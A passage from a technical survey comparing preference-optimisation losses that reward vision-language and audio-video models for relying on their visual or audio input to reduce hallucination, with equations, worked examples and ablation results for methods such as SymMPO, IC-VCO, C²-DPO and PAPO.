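As a control, the same work compares the image loss with standard DPO on similarly damaged images. The ViLP test uses images that contradict what the question suggests, and puts a misleading hint before each question. On ViLP, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 29.7% before training, 34.2% after training with the image loss and 31.0% after standard DPO on damaged images. On MM-Vet, the scores were 31.1, 32.3 and 30.3. So the gain probably doesn't come just from seeing damaged images. But the control may be unfairly weak, because it trains the model to prefer the right answer even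 when the damaged image no longer supports it, which could encourage guessing.

### SymMPO: two answers in opposite order

SymMPO avoids the dropped term by comparing answers within each image. It takes an image $m$ and a similar photograph $m'$, with a preferred answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. Under $m$, $y$ should beat $y'$, and under $m'$, $y'$ should beat $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big)$$

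Each bracket contains only one image, so $Z$ cancels. Ranking the answers in opposite orders also closes the shortcut through wording.

A small example with invented implicit rewards shows how this differs from the image preference loss.

| Answer | Photograph $m$: woman with phone | Photograph $m'$: woman with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| $y$: "A woman is talking on a cell phone" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $y'$: "A woman is drinking coffee" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

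SymMPO compares rewards within columns, which gives margins of 0.8 and 0.4. The image preference loss compares them within rows, which gives a margin of 0.5 for the phone caption and would give 0.7 if it were also applied to the other caption. Suppose $c$ is −0.8, so the true rewards in the first column are all 0.8 lower relative to the second. The column margins don't change, but the row margins become −0.3 and 1.5.

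Each pair of margins adds up to 1.2, with or without the shift. A method that uses both rows therefore drops two equal and opposite terms. They don't cancel completely, because the loss applies the sigmoid to each row separately. But at the start of training, when every margin is zero, the row and column losses have the same gradient. The gradients diverge only as the margins grow.

SymMPO also has a margin-consistency term. Let $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ be the two column margins before multiplication by $\beta$. The term is

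$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = (\Delta - \Delta')^2$$

Liu and colleagues justify the term by arguing that two similar images should produce preferences of similar strength. It may be better justified as a penalty on preferences based on wording. $\Delta - \Delta'$ equals the total log-ratio of $y$ under both images minus that of $y'$, so the term penalizes favouring one answer whatever the image.

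The full objective adds standard DPO on a separate pair of answers and an anchor loss for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SymMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The standard DPO loss can still reward wording cues, and the consistency term covers only the symmetric pairs.

Liu and colleagues removed the two new terms in turn, using LLaVA-1.5-7B.

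| Version | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR | HallusionBench overall accuracy | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 44.3% | 82.6% |
| Without the pair loss | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% | 43.2% | 81.7% |
| Without margin consistency | 2.40 | 54.2% | 21.1% | 44.5% | 82.0% |

The pair loss is the core of the method, yet response-level CHAIR was slightly better without it. Its clearest benefit is on MMHal-Bench, where it led to seven fewer hallucinated answers out of 96. Removing the margin consistency term hurt MMHal-Bench results more than removing the pair loss did, which is odd because in the phone and coffee example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the term adds only 0.0016 to a weighted pair loss of about 0.44. On long answers, $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ could differ by tens, which would give the term real influence. If they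 don't, the result is probably chance.

The pair loss also assumes that each answer is worse for the other image, which may not be true when the photographs are similar. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper on models that examine microscope slides of tissue, raises the same problem for similar slides retrieved from a collection. Its proposed alternative, Pair-DPO, uses a second real slide with the opposite verified finding. Editing the first slide isn't realistic because nobody can faithfully edit an image that large.

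### S-VCO: symmetric image pairs

Wu and colleagues' method, S-VCO, also gives each of two images its own answer, but it compares one answer across inputs. It adds a third input, the question without any image. Write $\ell(m,y)$ for an answer's log-ratio under image $m$ and $\ell(\varnothing,y)$ for its log-ratio without an image. The two losses for answer $y$ are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(m,y) - \ell(\varnothing,y)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(\varnothing,y) - \ell(m',y)]\big)$$

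S-VCO uses two losses, one to make the answer more likely with the matching image than with no image, and one to make it less likely with the contradicting image than with no image. It then repeats both losses for $y'$ with the images swapped, which guards against a model that learns to lower an answer's probability whenever the image is edited.

A test on 1,000 image pairs motivated the use of a no-image input. Wu and colleagues measured how well a vision-language model predicted a caption with the matching image, with a contradicting image and with no image. It did best with no image and worst with the matching one. Style may explain part of this, since a model given an image may favour text longer than a caption. But that wouldn't explain why the model did worse with the matching image than with the contradicting one.

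Splitting the comparison in two discourages the model from only making the answer less likely under the rejected image. Suppose the answer's log-ratio is 0 under the true image and −20 under the rejected image. If the no-image log-ratio is 0, the attend loss stays at 0.693. However, the model can still lower the combined loss by making the answer less likely without an image. With both $\beta$ values at 0.1, moving the no-image log-ratio to −10 reduces the sum from 0.820 to 0.626, although the answer is no more likely under the true image. The published objective has no anchor loss to raise that probability directly.

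S-VCO keeps the mismatch in $Z$ because each of its four comparisons involves two different inputs. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the dropped terms sum to zero over the four comparisons, as they do over the two rows of the phone and coffee example, but each comparison still has its own dropped term.

Wu and colleagues tested variants on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with about 11,000 image pairs. The average relative improvement over nine measures was 8.59% for the full method and 5.98% without the swapped half. With the same number of unfiltered pairs and their original captions, it was 6.83%. Ordinary fine-tuning on both images and their answers made the model 1.96% worse. The last result is the most informative because fine-tuning used the same images and answers but gave the model no comparison to learn from.

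The case for symmetry is weaker because leaving out the swapped half also removes half the comparisons, and more than half of the resulting gap comes from the two MMHal-Bench measures. The hallucination rates on that benchmark were 35% and 39%, a difference of about four answers.

### IC-VCO: two images in one context

IC-VCO makes the input identical on both sides by showing the model both images at once. The question then needs an instruction specifying which image to use, such as "respond based on the first image". Here $M_{12}$ is the two images together, $\hat q$ is the question with an instruction to use $m$, and $\hat q'$ is the question with an instruction to use $m'$. The model should prefer $y$ to $y'$ given $(M_{12}, \hat q)$, and $y'$ to $y$ given $(M_{12}, \hat q')$. Both responses in each comparison share an input, so $Z(M_{12}, \hat q)$ cancels in the first comparison and $Z(M_{12},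 \hat q')$ cancels in the second. Deng and colleagues randomize the order of the images so that the model can't associate a position with the original.

People usually ask about one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single images. Its single-image loss is essentially SymMPO's pair loss, which ranks $y$ above $y'$ under $m$ and reverses the order under $m'$. On edited data, IC-VCO's single-image loss scores only the words that differ between the two answers.

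A distillation loss then links the two parts. Let $p_{\text{multi}}$ be the modelled probability that the right answer wins when the model sees both images, and $p_{\text{single}}$ the same probability with one image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -p_{\text{multi}} \log p_{\text{single}} - (1-p_{\text{multi}}) \log(1-p_{\text{single}})$$

This loss applies only if $p_{\text{multi}}$ is above 0.5 and $p_{\text{single}}$ is below $p_{\text{multi}}$. The first condition excludes pairs that the two-image part ranks wrongly. The second prevents the loss from pulling down a single-image preference that is already stronger. Training holds $p_{\text{multi}}$ fixed in this loss, so the two-image part doesn't move towards the single-image part.

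For example, let $p_{\text{multi}}$ be 0.9 and $p_{\text{single}}$ be 0.6. The distillation loss pushes the single-image margin up with a strength of 0.3, the difference between the two. The single-image DPO loss already pushes the same margin up with a strength of 0.4. Multiplying these strengths by the losses' weights in the objective, 0.3 and 1.75, gives 0.09 and 0.70. Distillation therefore adds emphasis to pairs that the model ranks better with both images in view. It passes on one number per pair and no information about which visual detail mattered.

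The ablations on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images fit this small role.

| Version of IC-VCO | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.35 |
| Without the single-image part | 62.69 |
| Without distillation | 63.04 |
| Distillation without the two conditions | 63.22 |
| Distillation without holding $p_{\text{multi}}$ fixed | 63.12 |
| Without the anchor losses | 61.15 |

Raising the threshold for $p_{\text{multi}}$ from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 moved the average by up to 0.23 points with no consistent pattern, so the 0.31 points from distillation could be mostly noise. The anchor losses matter far more than any other part in the table. The single-image part adds less than a point, so most of what the model learns from two-image prompts seems to carry over to ordinary questions.

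The table has no run without the new idea, the two-image part. The closest substitute is the same study's SymMPO run, which omits SymMPO's separate text loss and scored 62.11. About two thirds of IC-VCO's 1.24-point lead comes from one benchmark, BLINK, several of whose tasks show the model more than one image. IC-VCO also started from a model fine-tuned on additional two-image examples. Practice with several images, rather than a cleaner objective, could explain much of the lead.

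Image order also affected the two-image part, which was 8.4 points more accurate when the target image came second. The single-image part's accuracy differed by only 0.6 points, so distillation transferred little of this bias.

### Whether the dropped term lowers scores

Deng and colleagues tried to measure how much the mismatch hurts performance by training one model to compare two answers under one image and another to compare one answer under two images. The model trained with the mismatched loss scored 1.97 points lower on synthetic images and 0.56 points lower on edited ones.

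The smaller gap on edited images is consistent with the objection, since two nearly identical images should have similar values of $Z$. But with synthetic images, a model can also lower the mismatched loss by recognising the generator's style, which doesn't help it choose between two answers under the same image. Edited images have fewer such cues, so the gap would shrink even if $Z$ had no effect.

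In a second test, Deng and colleagues included both images in the input and compared the same answer under the two instructions. This also lowered scores, but by less. Both explanations again predict a small drop. The two inputs differ by only a word or so, and they contain the same images, so image style can't distinguish one input from the other.

A cleaner experiment would keep the comparison fixed and add a random offset, say between −0.8 and 0.8, to each pair's image margin. If scores barely changed, errors of that size in $c$ could hardly explain a two-point loss.

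The wider comparison by Deng and colleagues gives little sign that the mismatch greatly hurts performance. mDPO contains the mismatched loss and SymMPO avoids it, yet their averages differ by at most 0.18 points across two models and two datasets. S-VCO, which also has the mismatch, trails SymMPO by about 0.7 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave but leads it by 0.1 to 0.2 points on LLaVA-OneVision. The objection is a sound criticism of the derivation, but if dropping the term seriously hurt performance, SymMPO should lead more consistently.

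## Other ways to reward use of the image

The image preference loss compares one answer's reward under two images. This leaves an unknown normalising term and lets a model lower the loss by recognising damaged images. Other methods reward a model for depending on its input without making this comparison, or apply the idea to captions, sound and video.

### Contextual preference gain

C²-DPO, the method of Ko and colleagues, is based on their contextual preference gain. Write $x$ for an input with a helpful caption, $x'$ for the same input without it, and $M$ for the reward margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. The gain is

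$$\text{CPG}(x,x') = M(x) - M(x')$$

Each margin compares two answers to the same input, so the normalising term cancels within it. A rule learned from the wording adds the same amount to both margins, so it cancels between them.

Writing out the implicit rewards makes it clearer what a gain of zero means:

$$\text{CPG} = \beta\,(D_\theta - D_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x')} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x')}$$

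$D_\pi$ measures how much more the caption helps the preferred answer than the rejected one, and the gain is the change in that influence since training began. The gain stayed close to zero after standard DPO, which suggests that training hardly changed how the model used the caption. Ko and colleagues call DPO "context-blind" because of this result, but that claim is too strong, since a model that relied heavily on captions from the start would also have a gain near zero.

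C²-DPO adds the gain to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log\sigma\big(\text{CPG}(x,x')\big) + \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

The middle term rewards a higher gain, and the last term keeps the model from raising the gain by getting worse without the caption. Since the middle term didn't reduce hallucination without the last term, the correlation between higher gain and less hallucination is weak evidence that raising the gain is enough to reduce hallucination.

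Ko and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL-2B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 36% lower, in relative terms, than with standard DPO on the same data with captions. They also report a 60% relative drop at the object level, but their figures, 1.6% and 1.0%, give a drop of 38%.

The supplementary tests are more relevant to image use, because some of them degrade the image and keep the caption.

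| Training of Qwen2-VL-2B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO with captions | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| C²-DPO, caption removed | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| C²-DPO, caption from another example | 1.6% | 17.1% |
| C²-DPO, noise added to the image | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| C²-DPO, image removed | 1.6% | 18.2% |

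Adding captions to the DPO inputs made a far larger difference than the C²-DPO loss. On AMBER, the two versions that degrade the image did slightly worse than DPO with captions, though the gaps are well within sampling error. Ko and colleagues suggest that degrading the image removes the evidence the answer should be based on. The last loss term might add to the problem, because it trains the model to prefer the right answer with the image removed, which is the kind of learning that image rewards are meant to prevent.

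The main version rewards the model for using a correct text description, so its success isn't evidence that the model relies more on the image. It does seem to help when captions are incomplete. When captions were masked with a probability of 0.5 during training, the response-level rate was 13.0% for DPO and 8.4% for C²-DPO, a much larger gap than in the main comparison.

### Visual guidance and word-level preferences

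V-DPO, which Xie, Li and colleagues published in 2024, pushes the model away from what it would answer without the image. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, describe it as adding a divergence term to preference learning that discourages reliance on a text-only policy. In general, a reward of this kind has the form

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid q)\big)$$

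The divergence grows as the image changes the model's distribution over answers, whether or not the change makes the answer more accurate. The training signal for accuracy therefore has to come from the preference data.

V-DPO also has its own training pairs, which feature unusual scenes, such as someone cutting a rock instead of a cake. A language prior favours the cake, so the model has to use the image to get these right.

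Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, compare V-DPO with standard DPO and with their own method.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER F1 on relations | HallusionBench overall accuracy | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 62.4 | 48.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, RLHF-V pairs | 34.5% | 64.6 | 51.3% | 2.08 |
| V-DPO, RLHF-V pairs | 27.3% | 64.1 | 51.6% | 2.16 |
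| V-DPO, AI-made pairs | 30.5% | 61.1 | 55.3% | 2.36 |
| P²-DPO, self-generated pairs | 26.7% | 70.9 | 55.6% | 2.43 |

When trained on the same RLHF-V pairs, V-DPO had an AMBER hallucination rate 7.2 points lower than standard DPO's. Its HallusionBench accuracy was almost the same, although one would expect a reward for visual dependence to help with that benchmark's altered figures. That accuracy rose by 3.7 points only when V-DPO used the AI-made pairs, which suggests that the data contributed more than the divergence term. The same pairs also lowered the score on relations below its starting value.

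*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines preferences between images with preferences about individual words. The paper motivates this with the finding that, after DPO on text pairs, the model's internal representations of images and text still matched poorly, and those of accurate and hallucinated descriptions were hard to tell apart.

Word-level training can concentrate on a single word, such as "bench", instead of spreading the signal over a whole caption, but a model can still learn to avoid that word even when the photograph shows a bench. Only the image preferences can make the training signal depend on the image.

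### Pairs built from the model's own answers

P²-DPO creates its preference pairs by changing the model's visual input. Zhang and colleagues observed that a model often attends to the right part of an image and still answers wrongly. They use the model's attention map to find the most relevant region and crop it. The model generates the preferred answer from the full image, the crop and a prompt that directs it to the relevant details, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. Standard DPO then compares the two answers under the original image.

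For another set of pairs, the model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image. The preferred answer comes from the clean image, with a decoding rule that favours tokens the clean image makes more likely than the noisy one does:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\text{logits}_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\text{logits}_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The model writes both answers, so these pairs avoid training it on text it would never produce. But the preferred answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. The researchers filtered 5,733 pairs by fluency and by how strongly the reference model favoured one answer, which left 5,446 for training. They then had another model, Qwen3-Max, judge the original pairs against human-written answers. It flagged 510 as invalid. The filter had removed 236 of these, so 274 remained in the training data, about 5% of those pairs.

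P²-DPO also has a calibration loss. Write $m^+$ for the image with the added crop and $m^-$ for the image with the region erased:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m^+,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m^-,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m^+,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m^-,q)}\right)$$

The second logarithm contains only the frozen reference model, so it affects the strength of each update but not its direction. The update raises the preferred answer's probability under $m^+$ relative to its probability under $m^-$, as the image preference loss would. It has the same weakness, because the model can lower the loss by making the answer less likely under the erased image. P²-DPO has no anchor loss to keep the answer's probability from falling under the intact image.

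Removing the calibration loss raised the AMBER hallucination rate from 29.3% to 33.1% and lowered HallusionBench accuracy from 55.6% to 53.4%. This is evidence that the loss helps, but part of the 3.8-point AMBER difference could be noise, because the full method's rate is 29.3% in this comparison and 26.7% in the main one. The overall benefit also varies by model: P²-DPO lowered the AMBER rate from 29.0% to 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3B version.

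The noisy-image pairs in P²-DPO push the model in the opposite direction to an image reward. mDPO trains the model to make the right answer less likely when the image is damaged. P²-DPO applies DPO to the model's answers to the clean and noisy images, using the noisy image as input for both, so the model learns to prefer the clean-image answer even when it sees only the noisy image.

This makes sense if the noise leaves the relevant evidence visible, but otherwise the training rewards guessing. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the images in POPE, the yes-or-no test of object presence. At a moderate noise level, P²-DPO's F1 score was over 4 points higher than the original model's. They also found that the trained model correctly answered questions about images that people struggled to recognise. They interpret this as robustness, but a model with a better language prior could give the same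 answers.

### Sound and video

Models that take sound as well as video can hallucinate content in one because of what is in the other. For example, a model shown a video of a silent police car may report a siren. Rewarding use of the input as a whole wouldn't correct this error, because the model did use the video. A useful reward has to specify which input the question concerns.

MoD-DPO does this by asking for sensitivity to the relevant input and invariance to the irrelevant one. For a question $q$ about a video $v$ with audio $a$, Chaubey and colleagues corrupt each input separately, which gives $v'$ and $a'$. To the usual reward and KL penalty they add two terms, which training maximizes:

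$$-\beta_{\text{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a',v,q)\big) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v',q)\big)$$

For questions about the video, the answer should change when the video is corrupted but not when the sound is. The reverse holds for questions about sound. Chaubey and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ lower than $\beta_{\text{sens}}$ because the input that the question isn't about can still help, as when barking confirms that the animal on screen is a dog.

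To turn this objective into a DPO-style loss, they treat the model's outputs for the corrupted inputs as fixed during each update. Let $\Lambda$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The reward margin becomes

$$M = \tau\,\Lambda_\theta(a,v) - \beta\,\Lambda_{\text{ref}}(a,v) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,\Lambda'(a',v) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,\Lambda'(a,v')$$

where $\Lambda'$ marks the fixed outputs. Solving the stated objective gives $\tau = \beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} - \beta_{\text{sens}}$. The paper has a plus sign before $\beta_{\text{sens}}$, which changes the strength of the updates but not their direction.

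Only $\Lambda_\theta(a,v)$ carries a gradient, so each pair pushes the model in the same direction as standard DPO, and the corrupted inputs only change the pair's weight. If the model still ranks the right answer higher when the video is corrupted, the margin grows and the pair gets less weight. MoD-DPO therefore resembles Li and colleagues' method, which reweights pairs that are easy for a text-only model, more than it resembles the image preference loss. It doesn't directly reward the model for giving worse answers on corrupted inputs, but it also never trains the model to distinguish those inputs from the originals.

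An extended version, MoD-DPO++, penalizes answers that are likely from the question alone by adding $-\gamma \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)$ to the reward. In the printed loss, this penalty is a separate term that contains only the frozen reference model, so it has no gradient and can't affect training. Moving it inside the sigmoid, as the reward formula implies, would change how much each pair counts, but pairs for which the language prior favours the wrong answer would count for less. The code may differ from the printed formula.

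The training set has about 18,100 examples. Each rejected answer includes information from the wrong input, such as a sound when the question is about what is visible. Chaubey and colleagues report that MoD-DPO++ beat standard DPO and *OmniDPO* (2025), an earlier method for sound and video, on two benchmarks of cross-modal hallucination, AVHBench and CMM. They trained MoD-DPO++ for a quarter as many epochs to keep the amount of computation similar.

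In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) focus on sounds that models infer from pictures. When they gave a model more video frames, its accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. Adding sound raised accuracy on questions about the video from 61.5% to 77.2%. They concluded that the video misleads the model about sound more than sound misleads it about the video.

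Their method, ACPO, replaces the soundtrack $a_A$ of a video $v_A$ with the soundtrack $a_B$ of another clip. It then trains on two kinds of preference:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attribution:}\quad & (v_A,a_B),\ y_B^{\text{sound}} \succ (v_A,a_B),\ y_A^{\text{visual}}\\
\text{sensitivity:}\quad & (v_A,a_A),\ y_A^{\text{joint}} \succ (v_A,a_B),\ y_A^{\text{joint}}
\end{aligned}$$

In an attribution pair, the model receives a new soundtrack and should describe that sound instead of the picture. A sensitivity pair compares one caption's scores under two soundtracks, which applies the image preference loss to sound.

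Baid and colleagues trained only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model in Video-LLaMA2-7B. ACPO raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound from 74.0% to 79.9%, compared with 78.4% for OmniDPO. ACPO's training data also include the kinds of pairs that OmniDPO uses, so the soundtrack swaps add roughly 1.5 points. On CMM questions about sounds that the video misleadingly suggests, the model correctly denied 82.0% of absent sounds, up from 64.5%. Part of the improvement came from the model reporting sounds less often. On AVHBench, precision rose from 68.6% to 78.2%, but recall fell from 88.5% to 82.8%, so the model also missed more real sounds.

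Training on sensitivity pairs alone lowered accuracy on questions about the video below the base model's. The joint caption also describes the video, and that part stays true when the soundtrack changes, so these pairs penalize correct statements about the video. Attribution pairs seem to reduce this problem without eliminating it. In one of Baid and colleagues' examples, ACPO's description of a packaged sandwich mentioned only crumpling plastic.

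### Image use in online reinforcement learning

All these methods train on stored pairs of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a reward for each. Developers often use this approach for reasoning, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A correct guess from the text of the question therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the diagram.

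Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors made by a GRPO-trained model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. In one, the model assigned a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for the difference between the model's outputs with the full image and with a masked copy $m_{\text{mask}}$:

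$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid m_{\text{mask}},q)\big) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

Here $o$ is an answer the model generated, and $H$ is the entropy of its predictions, which is high when it spreads probability over many possible tokens. Unlike the image margin, the KL term contains no reference model, so it measures how much the model depends on the image now, rather than how much that dependence has changed since training began. The KL term applies to both right and wrong answers, and only the GRPO part favours correct ones.

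The table shows average accuracy over all benchmark scores and over those that depend most on the image. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model and base algorithm | All, without PAPO | All, with PAPO | Image-dependent, without PAPO | Image-dependent, with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 54.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |
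| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 51.8% | 59.8% |

Scores improved in all five comparisons, and perception errors fell by 30.5%. The paper's largest relative gains, 17.5% across all benchmarks and 19.1% on the image-dependent ones, come from the last row, where training collapsed in the run without PAPO. The overall gains of two to three points in the other rows are a better guide to PAPO's effect. For the 7B model with GRPO, about three quarters of the improvement on image-dependent tasks comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

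PAPO can also cause a collapse of its own, because the KL term has no upper limit and the model can keep increasing it without answering better. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. The 7B model collapsed at $\gamma = 0.02$, a setting that worked for the 3B model. It then filled its reasoning with unrelated words, while the entropy of its predictions rose with both the full image and the masked one.

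The formula used to estimate the KL term may contribute. For each sampled answer, the estimate is $r - \log r - 1$, where $r is usually the answer's probability with the masked image divided by its probability with the full image. Wang, Guo and colleagues invert this ratio, so the estimate grows exponentially with the log of the full-image probability divided by the masked-image probability. When that log-ratio is 3, the estimate is 16.1 instead of 2.0. If their code follows the printed definition, a model can earn very large rewards from a few extreme answers.

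Their fix is to penalize both entropies, using the last two terms in the objective. On the 7B model with $\gamma = 0.02$, this prevented the collapse and gave the 61.7% in the table. Penalizing only the entropy with the full image also prevented it (61.1%), as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model (60.4%). Penalizing only the entropy with the masked image merely delayed the collapse. None of these penalties made training work at $\gamma = 0.04$, so the fix widens the range of usable settings but doesn't remove the incentive.

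The choice of mask matters here, as it does for rejected images. Hiding 60% of the image in random patches worked better than hiding the most prominent objects, but Jiang and colleagues got their best results by damaging key regions. Wang, Guo and colleagues suspect that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to every object indiscriminately. A completely black image gave a smaller gain and led to faster collapse.

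*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) adds short questions about the image with answers that a program can check. This rewards the model for reading the image correctly, and such a reward is harder to exploit than one based on a divergence. Its effectiveness still depends on the questions, since a model could answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the image.

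*Omni-R1* (2026) trains a model that generates images as part of its reasoning. Its perception reward measures how smoothly the visual codes vary across each generated image. A smooth image can still misrepresent the one in the question, so this reward addresses the quality of the generated images more than the model's use of the original.

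## What image rewards do to hallucination and to dependence on the image

Most published results on image rewards compare a trained model with the same model before training, or with another team's method. These comparisons mix the effect of the image loss with the effects of better text pairs, the anchor loss and other changes. Ablations, in which a team repeats its own training with one loss removed, come closer to isolating the effect of the image loss. They suggest that it often reduces hallucination, but by much less than the headline improvements. There is less evidence on whether it also makes a model's answers depend more on the image.

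### How much of MFPO's improvement comes from the image loss

Jiang and colleagues report that MFPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level CHAIR from 53.6% to 13.4%, about the same as the 13.6% they list for GPT-4V. On MMHal-Bench, however, the MFPO model hallucinated in 49% of its answers, compared with 28% for GPT-4V.

Training on text pairs with the anchor loss but without the image loss lowered the rate by 31.7 points, to 21.9%. Adding the image loss lowered it by another 8.5 points, so about four fifths of the total 40.2-point improvement did not require the image loss.

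Training on image pairs with the anchor loss, but without the text loss, gave 24.4%, almost as good as the result with text pairs. The anchor loss may account for most of the improvement, because it acts like fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which in this case are human corrections. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, cut the rate from 55.7% to 28.0% just by fine-tuning on corrected answers. A run with the anchor alone would show how much it contributes. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* gives some indirect evidence. Its method, Image-DPO, trains on image pairs with neither a text loss nor an anchor, and it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level CHAIR only from 49.1% to 45.0%.

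Even the 8.5 points may overstate the contribution of MFPO's image loss. The 13.4% model was trained on the data in easy-to-hard order, and without that order the rate was 16.0%. Jiang and colleagues don't mention the order when they describe the loss ablation. The other runs probably used it too, since the full version in that ablation is the 13.4% model. But if the 21.9% run trained on all the data at once, it should be compared with the 16.0% run, and the image loss contributed 5.9 points.

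Jiang and colleagues list a response-level CHAIR of 49.0% for standard DPO and 13.4% for MFPO, but this gap reflects different data and training setups as well as different losses. Seven of the eight scores they give for DPO are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published for their own run, and the eighth, AMBER coverage, is 55.5% instead of 55.1%. Wang and colleagues trained on Silkie pairs, while MFPO's main run used RLHF-V's human corrections.

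Jiang and colleagues also compared MFPO with mDPO on matching data. MFPO had a response-level CHAIR of 13.4% on RLHF-V and 14.7% on Silkie, compared with 29.3% and 35.7% for mDPO. MFPO's result was similar on both datasets, so RLHF-V's human corrections can't explain its lead. Having an image loss can't explain it either, because both methods have one. The remaining possible explanations are the rejected images, the order of training and any other differences between the runs.

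MFPO's lead over mDPO is much smaller on AMBER than on Object HalBench. In the main results, MFPO hallucinated in 22.5% of AMBER descriptions and mDPO in 24.5%, while their rates on Object HalBench were 13.4% and 35.7%. If MFPO had made the model much better at describing images in general, we would expect a clear lead on both benchmarks.

The results for larger models also suggest that the image loss has at most a small effect. LLaVA-1.5-13B trained with MFPO reached a response-level CHAIR of 11.4%. Jiang and colleagues list 12.2% for RLHF-V, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same human corrections without an image loss. They describe RLHF-V as LLaVA-1.5-13B, but Liu and colleagues list it as based on Muffin-13B, so the two results may come from different base models.

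### Removing only the image loss

Wang and colleagues' ablation of mDPO is the clearest, because they trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on the same data with every combination of the image and anchor losses. The table gives response-level CHAIR for the four runs, all of which include the standard DPO loss.

| | No anchor loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|
| No image loss | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Image loss | 34.3% | 27.0% |

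Bunny's rate was 43.0% before training, so standard DPO didn't help on this measure. Adding the image loss lowered the rate by 10.0 points without the anchor and by 13.3 points with it. Adding the anchor lowered the rate by 4.0 points without the image loss and by 7.3 points with it. The losses may reinforce each other, since each lowered the rate by 3.3 points more when the other was present, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

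mDPO adds both an image loss and an anchor loss to DPO, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate the effects of these losses. For Bunny, the anchor accounts for 4.0 to 7.3 of the 17.3 points between the two methods, depending on which loss is added first. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang and colleagues report 49.0% with DPO and 35.7% with mDPO, but they don't report the effect of each loss separately. If the losses act on LLaVA as they do on Bunny, the image loss probably explains most of this gap.

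Other teams have removed the part of their method that contrasts images and kept the rest. For SymMPO, this is the pair loss.

| Method and model | Response-level CHAIR without the image contrast | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
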